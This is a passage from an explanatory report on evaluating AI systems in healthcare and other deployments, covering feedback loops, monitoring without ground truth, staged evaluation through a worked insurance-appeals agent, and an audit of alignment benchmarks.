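Twenty more patients die, but the model appears to have improved because more of the deaths it predicted now happen. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have no reason to stop using the model.

Successful prevention can make a model appear less accurate. Suppose a model labels 100 of 200 people as high risk for a heart attack. Without treatment, 40 of them have one, compared with 10 of the others, and the AUC is 0.70. Doctors then give the high-risk group a preventive drug, and only 15 have a heart attack. The AUC falls to 0.56 and the positive predictive value falls from 40% to 15%, although the model has helped prevent 25 heart attacks. A hospital might withdraw the model as inaccurate. Retraining it on the new records could be just as harmful. The new version would estimate the high-risk group's risk at 15%, and if doctors therefore stopped prescribing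 the drug, the risk would return to 40%.

A change in AUC can be a good or bad sign, depending on whom doctors treated before they had the model and whom they treat with it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive this for a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, doctors previously treated everyone or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Treated with the model | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
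|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

They also examine *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the people it gives a 40% risk go on to have the event. In the same simple case, they prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to patients. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect. Both of the invented models above would lose their calibration, one while harming patients and the other while helping them. Drift can also cause a loss of calibration, so the loss is a reason to investigate but doesn't show whether the model is helping or harming patients.

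Hospitals can track patients' outcomes directly, but other changes in care can distort a comparison of outcomes before and after a model is introduced. van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial that randomises clinicians. They add that monitoring guidance from US and European regulators concentrates on predictive performance, and that measuring this would not reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example.

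Acting on a prediction can also prevent hospitals from collecting evidence against it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies patients ECMO, which uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body, if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Suppose the rule excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant, and ECMO later improves enough to save some of them. The hospital will not find out, because none of these patients receives it. The problem arises even if the prediction is right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also counts predictions as self-fulfilling if they change only how an outcome comes about. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the record doesn't show whether the treatment could have saved them.

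*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using data on patients whom doctors treated despite predictions of a poor outcome. Those data could be misleading too, since doctors may have treated these patients because they looked stronger than their scores indicated.

### Monitoring without the right answers

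After deployment, a team often finds out late, or never, whether a model's output was right. A missed cancer may take two years to cause symptoms, and nobody checks most of a chatbot's answers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats monitoring as a statistical problem, in which a team has to judge from noisy and incomplete data whether a system is still within agreed limits.

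A team can monitor some things without knowing the correct answers, including missing inputs, empty fields, response times, the spread of scores, the share of cases flagged and how often staff follow the output. These measurements are good at revealing a broken data feed but poor at revealing a loss of accuracy. In the example at the start of this report, the X-ray program flags 18 of 20 cancers and 98 healthy people among 1,000 patients, so its flag rate is 11.6%. If its sensitivity halves, the flag rate falls only to 10.7%. That is nine fewer flags, and the number of flags varies by chance with a standard deviation of about ten. A rise to 13.2% could mean that cancer has become twice as common or that specificity has slipped from 90% to about 88%, and the flag rate alone cannot show which.

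Frequent checks produce false alarms. If a team tests for a change every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. The team needs a stricter threshold for each test, or a method designed for repeated checks.

To estimate accuracy, someone has to find the right answer for a random sample of cases. Doctors normally follow up flagged X-rays anyway, but missed cancers are among the unflagged ones. In the example, staff would have to investigate about 440 unflagged patients to find one missed cancer.

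User feedback is cheaper but much less informative. In the Brussels pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. In hospital-wide use, staff gave 190 ratings, which covered fewer than 1% of answers. At the pilot's rate, they would have given about 1,200. Griot and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers rated more often because they were unusually keen and knew researchers were studying them. Staff were also busy, rating took extra clicks, and few people had a reason to comment on an answer that was good enough.

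Individual ratings could also be misleading. One physician rated an answer positively while commenting that it misreported an eye operation. Another reported a hallucination when the assistant said doctors were considering palliative care, which was not in the patient's notes but turned out to be true. But the feedback helped expose a fault in the system. Physicians noticed that the assistant left out pathology results, which the hospital's software had not indexed correctly.

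Griot and colleagues suggest reviewing a regular sample of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers. People would still need to check some of the answers the second model accepts.

### Operational data as evidence

Negative ratings of the Brussels assistant fell from 2.7% of answers in the pilot to about 0.5% in routine use, mainly because staff gave feedback less often, not because the assistant was wrong less often. Positive ratings fell at least as sharply, and the negative share of all ratings rose from 47% to 53%.

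*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make this mistake with data that organisations collect for monitoring or to satisfy regulators. Its main example is automated driving. In California, companies testing such cars on public roads have had to report disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. A company that tests on quiet roads can report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a busy city, even if their systems are equally good. Federal crash reports leave out the number of miles driven, so a company with ten times as many cars on the road will tend to look more dangerous. Some companies also have better information about crashes than others, and several reports can describe the same crash.

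Reporting mileage alongside crash counts helps, but a comparison with human drivers is fair only if the roads and conditions match. One study compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with human benchmarks. Serious crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in them takes hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo's mileage records made the study possible, but the company has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues would still allow companies to take part in such studies, but ask them to disclose their definitions and methods and to let outsiders repeat the analysis where possible.

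The proposed "evaluation contract" sets out, before anyone interprets the data, what a comparison requires. It specifies the ability being measured, the outcome that represents it, the number of opportunities for that outcome, the conditions covered, how events are recorded and who can check the analysis. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether its X-ray program misses more cancers than it did a year ago needs the number of X-rays and the mix of patients for both years. It must also have searched for missed cancers in the same way each time.

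Evaluators also need to define success in advance. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a dispute in which two sides drew different conclusions from the same data because they defined fairness differently. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, was unfair because its false-alarm rates differed by race. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for each group.

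Lin and colleagues have not tested their proposed contract in practice. Their advice to plan the records before launch is still sound, because a hospital that has not counted its unreadable images or noted which model version produced each score may be unable to reconstruct that information a year later.

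## Designing an end-to-end evaluation

Few organisations can begin with a controlled trial, and most should not, because cheaper tests find many failures first. A staged evaluation starts with the cheapest test and moves to the next only if the system passes. The costs in the table are rough estimates for one hospital evaluating one system, not published figures.

| Stage | Question it answers | What it cannot detect | Rough cost |
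|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone test | Can the model do the task on prepared inputs? | Problems with local inputs, other software or people | Hours to days, mostly for computing and grading |
| Replay on local records | Does it still work on this hospital's past cases? | Late or missing live data, and any reaction to the output | One to four weeks for an analyst and a few expert graders |
| Integration tests | Do the connected parts exchange data correctly and fail safely? | Wrong answers in the right format | Two to six weeks of engineering |
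| Silent trial | Does the system work on live inputs, and in time? | Whether people would read, believe or act on the output | One to six months, with little staff time except for grading |
| Supervised pilot | How do a few operators use it, and which errors do they catch? | Small effects, rare harms, and what people do without a second check | One to three months, with more staff time than normal work |
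| Controlled comparison | Does the workflow achieve more with the system than without it? | Rare harms, later changes, and results elsewhere | Months to years, usually the most expensive stage |
| Monitoring | Is the system still working? | Often, the cause of a change | A few hours a week for as long as the system runs |

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, recommend a similar path for diagnostic AI, from validation at outside hospitals to surveillance after launch. The earlier stages are still necessary when later ones are planned, because if a controlled comparison finds no benefit, the team needs the earlier results to work out whether the model, the data feed or the way people used the output was responsible.

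Skipping a quick stage of evaluation can let problems reach deployment. IBM's Watson recommended cancer treatments in hundreds of hospitals after limited validation, and IBM discontinued it in 2022. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) lists Watson's problems as synthetic training data, a bias towards one institution and a poor fit with local practice. A few weeks of replay on a hospital's own records might have exposed the poor fit.

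### A worked case: appeals against insurance denials

Suppose a US hospital is considering an AI agent that drafts appeals to insurers. When an insurer refuses to approve a scan, drug or operation, the hospital can appeal by sending a letter arguing that the patient meets the insurer's rules. The hospital receives 600 such denials a month. Its twelve appeals specialists have time to contest 400, and they win half of those. The agent would read the denial, the patient's record and the insurer's policy, then draft a letter for a specialist to check, correct and send.

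The hospital writes its plan before it tests anything.

| Element | The hospital's choice |
|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One denial, whether or not anyone appeals it |
| Comparator | Specialists using their present templates, with the same number of working hours |
| Operators | All twelve specialists, not only volunteers |
| Process measures | Minutes per appeal, share of appeals sent before the deadline |
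| Outcome measures | Share of denials overturned within 60 days, share of patients who then receive the treatment |
| Harms | False statements in letters, one patient's data in another's letter, delays to urgent or difficult cases |
| Stopping rule | Pause after any letter containing another patient's data, or if 6 or more of 100 audited letters contain a serious error |

Whether the agent appears to help can depend on the unit of analysis. With the agent, the specialists might contest 560 denials a month and win 45% of them, or 252. Success per letter would fall from 50% to 45%, because they would also be appealing weaker cases that they used to leave out. Success per denial, the figure that matters to patients, would rise from 33% to 42%.

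To set the stopping rule, the hospital needs to know how often its own staff make mistakes. If 2% of the letters they write without the agent contain a serious error, and letters written with the agent are no worse, a sample of 100 will contain six or more serious errors about 1.5% of the time, so six monthly audits carry a 9% risk of a needless pause. If 8% of the letters written with the agent contain a serious error, each audit has an 82% chance of triggering the pause.

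Someone also needs the authority to apply the rule. Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, wants hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) distinguishes between overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit and deciding that it is safe to restart. In the appeals office, any specialist could reject a draft, and the head of the office could suspend the agent. A manager outside the office, who has no appeals targets to meet, could decide when to restart it.

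The hospital begins with a standalone test of three models on 100 prepared denials with complete records. It drops one model because nine of that model's letters contain made-up test results.

The team next replays 300 of the hospital's own denials from the previous year. Both remaining models write excellent letters at first, but only because the records include the appeals that specialists later wrote, and the models copy from them. When the team cuts off each record at the date of the denial, the letters get worse and one model is clearly better than the other. The replay still cannot show how many appeals the agent would have won, because the insurers were responding to the specialists' letters.

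During integration tests, engineers discover that one insurer's website drops large attachments without an error message, so a letter can arrive without the scan it cites. They add a check for this. In a four-week silent trial, the agent then drafts a letter for every new denial while the specialists work as usual. One insurer has just changed its policy, and the agent keeps citing the old one. After the team corrects this, graders who do not know who wrote each letter find serious errors in 4% of the agent's drafts.

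In the supervised pilot, three specialists work with the drafts, and a colleague checks every letter before it goes out. The hospital plants a serious error in each of 40 drafts, and the specialists catch 26 of the 40 errors, or 65%. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, about 1.4% of letters (35% of 4%) would go out with a serious error. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 50% to 78%, so the share of letters with a serious error could be between 0.9% and 2%. Without such a test, the hospital would know only that a person looks at each letter. Schabacker similarly points out that a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray does not show how often reviewers catch serious errors.

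The hospital wants the controlled comparison to detect a rise in overturned denials from 33% to 40%. That takes about 1,500 denials, or two and a half months' worth, plus 60 days for the insurers to answer. The hospital randomly assigns each patient to one of two queues, and specialists spend the same number of hours on each. If they divided their time freely, some of the time saved by the agent would go to appeals in the other queue, and the comparison would understate the benefit. If 33% of denials were overturned in one queue and 42% in the other, the interval for the difference would run from about 4 to 14 percentage points.

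Even a clear benefit may not last. If many hospitals send more appeals, insurers may tighten their rules or use software to answer them. The success rate would then fall even though the letters were as good as before. If the hospital kept handling one in ten denials without the agent, it could tell whether appeals had become harder to win or the agent had got worse.

### The case for standalone tests

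The hospital would need most of a year to take one agent through all these stages. In that time, it could run the same standalone test on every new model within days of its release and compare the results directly. A standalone test can also catch a bad model before it reaches patients and staff, as it did when one of the three models invented test results.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is building a public service around these strengths. The programme, AITE, runs models on hidden data, so developers cannot have trained on the answers, and scores them all with the same metrics (NIST, 2026). It began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of datasets and tasks, more than any hospital could cover with controlled trials.

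Workflow results also transfer poorly from one organization to another. Any benefit for the hypothetical hospital depends on its insurers, staff and backlog. A hospital that already contests every denial would have no more appeals to file. Its specialists might save time, but the hospital would have to measure that separately.

The strongest objection to workflow trials may be that their results quickly become outdated. The AI Consult trial enrolled its last patients in July 2025, and its results appeared about a year later, in 2026. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which newer models had far surpassed by then, so few clinics choosing a model in 2026 would have wanted it.

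But the trial found that clinicians often followed only part of good advice. That will probably still be true with models newer than GPT-4o, and testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

Most device makers have not run such trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) could link only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the US by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Studies of only three devices measured patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search covered one trial registry and one database of publications, so it may have missed trials registered elsewhere. Lunde blames the lack of trials on poor financial incentives, a route to clearance based on similarity to earlier devices, and the difficulty of organising trials at several hospitals.

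### Making workflow evidence cheaper and longer-lasting

Organisations often introduce a system gradually, and choosing the order at random can give them a controlled comparison with little extra work. For example, a group of twelve clinics could switch a tool on in three randomly chosen clinics each month and use those still waiting as the comparison group. Every clinic would have the tool by the fourth month. The analysis has to allow for changes over time, such as a flu season, because more clinics have the tool in later months. Twelve clinics may also be too few to detect a small effect.

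An evaluation result can stay useful after the model changes if the team writes down, before launch, what a new model must achieve to replace the old one without another controlled comparison. The appeals hospital could require that the new model make no more serious errors than the old one on the same 300 stored denials, and then go through a two-week silent trial. Replaying 300 denials can rule out only large problems. Even if the new model makes no serious errors in 300 letters, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1%.

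The rules should also list the changes that do require a new comparison, such as allowing the agent to send letters itself. A large improvement in the drafts could also require one if it led specialists to check less carefully. The 65% catch rate from the pilot would then no longer apply, and the hospital would need to plant errors again.

Shared protocols would help with transfer. Ten hospitals with 150 denials each could together run the 1,500-denial comparison if they all used the same unit, comparator and outcome. They could also check whether the benefit varied between hospitals, although 150 denials each would reveal only large differences. Several groups have begun to standardise the planning. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, for example, has evaluators define success, including the acceptable uncertainty, before they select a method. In July 2026, institutes from ten countries and regions completed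 their first joint guidance on evaluating advanced AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments for their own goals. It was a draft open for comment until October 2026. A custom assessment will usually fit local needs better, but hospitals that all choose different outcomes to measure cannot pool their results.

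### When a standalone test is enough

A standalone test is enough to reject a model that fails at the basic task. It is also usually enough to choose between two similar models for an established workflow, provided that the test uses the same harness and realistic inputs, and that the operators' work will not change.

Some tasks need little more than a standalone test before launch because mistakes are easy to notice and fix. Suppose the hospital wants to use a model to sort incoming faxes by insurer. Anyone who receives the wrong fax can redirect it within a minute. The hospital can therefore test the model on 1,000 of last month's faxes, check that its connection to the fax system works, and then start using it and count the redirected faxes.

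The FDA's (2026) discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI offers another way to decide how much evidence a system needs. It considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the approach. The fax sorter acts independently, but its errors are trivial. The appeals agent's errors are serious. Although it only writes drafts, specialists missed more than a third of the planted errors, so in practice it acts more independently than its description suggests.

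An organisation can also estimate whether another stage is worth its cost:

value of a further test = chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided − cost of the test.

If the appeals agent costs $150,000 a year and there is a 30% chance that a comparison would lead the hospital to cancel it, the comparison saves an average of $45,000 in the first year, just enough to justify spending $40,000 on it. A small clinic that pays $15,000 a year for the agent would save only $4,500, so it should rely on a larger hospital's comparison and run its own short pilot. These figures leave out harm to patients, which could justify a much more expensive test.

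### An audit of alignment benchmarks

Developers also use standalone scores to support claims that a model is *aligned*, which roughly means that it behaves as its developers and users intend. A paper from May 2026 argues that such scores cannot support the same claim about a product built on the model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write a deployed system's behaviour as:

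B = f(M, S, C).

An end-to-end evaluation covers the model (M), everything built around it (S), such as instructions, memory and tools, and the context (C), including the users and the oversight. Two medical products might use the same model, but only one might ask about a patient's allergies and other medicines before answering a question about a drug. A test of the model alone would give both products the same score. This example shows that a model's score can fail to reflect a difference between products, but not that the difference is usually large.

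The researchers audited 16 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, Chatbot Arena and MMLU-Pro, to find out what current tests cover. Two trained coders, neither of them an author, read each benchmark's documentation and scored it on eight properties. They gave a 0 if the benchmark did not measure the property, a 1 if it touched on it, and a 2 if it measured it explicitly. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores and settled the other eight by discussion, with a senior colleague ruling on two of them.

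| Property | Benchmarks scoring 0 | Scoring 1 | Scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying an unclear request | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Letting the user steer how the model works | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping track of earlier turns | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Building shared understanding with the user | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Who has to correct misunderstandings | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Adapting to a particular user | 14 | 1 | 1 |
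| Realistic workflow and oversight | 5 | 10 | 1 |

None of the benchmarks measured whether a model helps its user check the answer, for example by stating its assumptions or pointing to evidence. One coder gave HELM, a broad set of language model tests, partial credit for this, but its final score was 0. Only τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's rules, got full marks for a realistic workflow. Ten others got partial credit, but this scoring was generous. Arena-Hard, for example, got partial credit because its prompts came from real users.

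Some of the zeros are unsurprising because MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard were designed to test knowledge and reasoning, not alignment. The audit also covers only benchmarks. Studies with human participants do measure how well people can check an answer, as Chanda and colleagues did when they gave physicians an AI system's citations.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether instructions could get models to help users check their answers. They gave 15 medical, legal and technical prompts to three models under four sets of instructions, one of which told the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and offer ways to check its answer. Raters scored the 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. With the checking instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping users check rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets,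 and Llama 4 Scout showed no clear improvement.

The experiment does not establish their conclusion that the gap cannot be closed at the level of the model. The models received prepared prompts, no real user took part, and nobody measured whether the additional text helped anyone find a mistake. The experiment was therefore a standalone evaluation of models with different instructions, and it still showed a large difference between them. Standalone tests could cover much more of what the audit found missing, although only a user study can show whether users catch more errors.

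The paper acknowledges that standalone tests are easier to scale and compare. It proposes running different models with the same fixed set of instructions and tools. It also recommends that developers replace a single alignment score with a profile that covers the model, its interactions with users, the effect of changing the software around it, and the deployments the claim applies to.

### What existing guidance asks for

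DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI are checklists of what medical researchers should report in a published study. Neither sets a passing score. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers early clinical studies of decision support systems. These studies are similar to the supervised pilot, and researchers should report who the users were, what training they received, how often they agreed with the system, what errors occurred and whether the developers changed the system during the study.

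CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends a general checklist for reporting randomised trials to cover trials of AI. Researchers who follow it report the version of the algorithm, how staff obtained the inputs and handled poor-quality ones, how the output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of errors. Baydili and colleagues still cited it in October 2026 as a standard for reporting AI trials, along with SPIRIT-AI, the equivalent for trial protocols.

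The US programmes cover other stages. The table compares all four.

| Guidance | Stage it mainly covers | What it provides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Supervised pilot | Reporting checklist | Published in 2022 |
| CONSORT-AI | Controlled comparison | Reporting checklist | Published in 2020, still in use |
| FDA's request for comment | Monitoring | Questions to hospitals, companies and the public | Comments closed in December 2025 |
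| NIST's ARIA programme | Standalone tests and trials with users | A method for testing applications at three levels | Pilot report in November 2025, planning manual in September 2026 |

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that tests on old data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asks which measures organisations use after deployment, where their data come from, what triggers closer investigation, and how users' behaviour affects performance over time. The document sets no requirements and states that it is not draft guidance.

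The FDA has since published an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which covers evaluation before and after a device reaches the market. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the paper drew hundreds of comments. In November, Schabacker said ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable, according to Health Data Management.

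ARIA is the only one of the four that runs tests itself. It runs fixed prompts through each application, has people try to make the application break its rules, and has people use it for an ordinary task. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

In the pilot, fixed prompts sometimes understated an application's risk and sometimes overstated it. NIST (2025) gives example scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. A travel planner scored 0.72 with fixed prompts and 2.36 with ordinary users, while a meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts and 2.80 with ordinary users. The scores from the tests with ordinary users include those users' opinions, but the pattern is the same for the five questions that trained annotators answered in both tests. From fixed prompts to ordinary users,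 the average on those questions rose from 0.7 to 2.1 for the travel planner and fell from 6.3 to 2.8 for the meal planner.

The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference. The meal planner had only eight, including ones that involved a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for hamburgers as raw as possible. Ordinary users probably asked for easier meals. These users were also told to imagine that they wanted a recipe or a trip, so ARIA's pilot measured how people interacted with the applications, but not whether anyone ate a safe meal or reached their destination.
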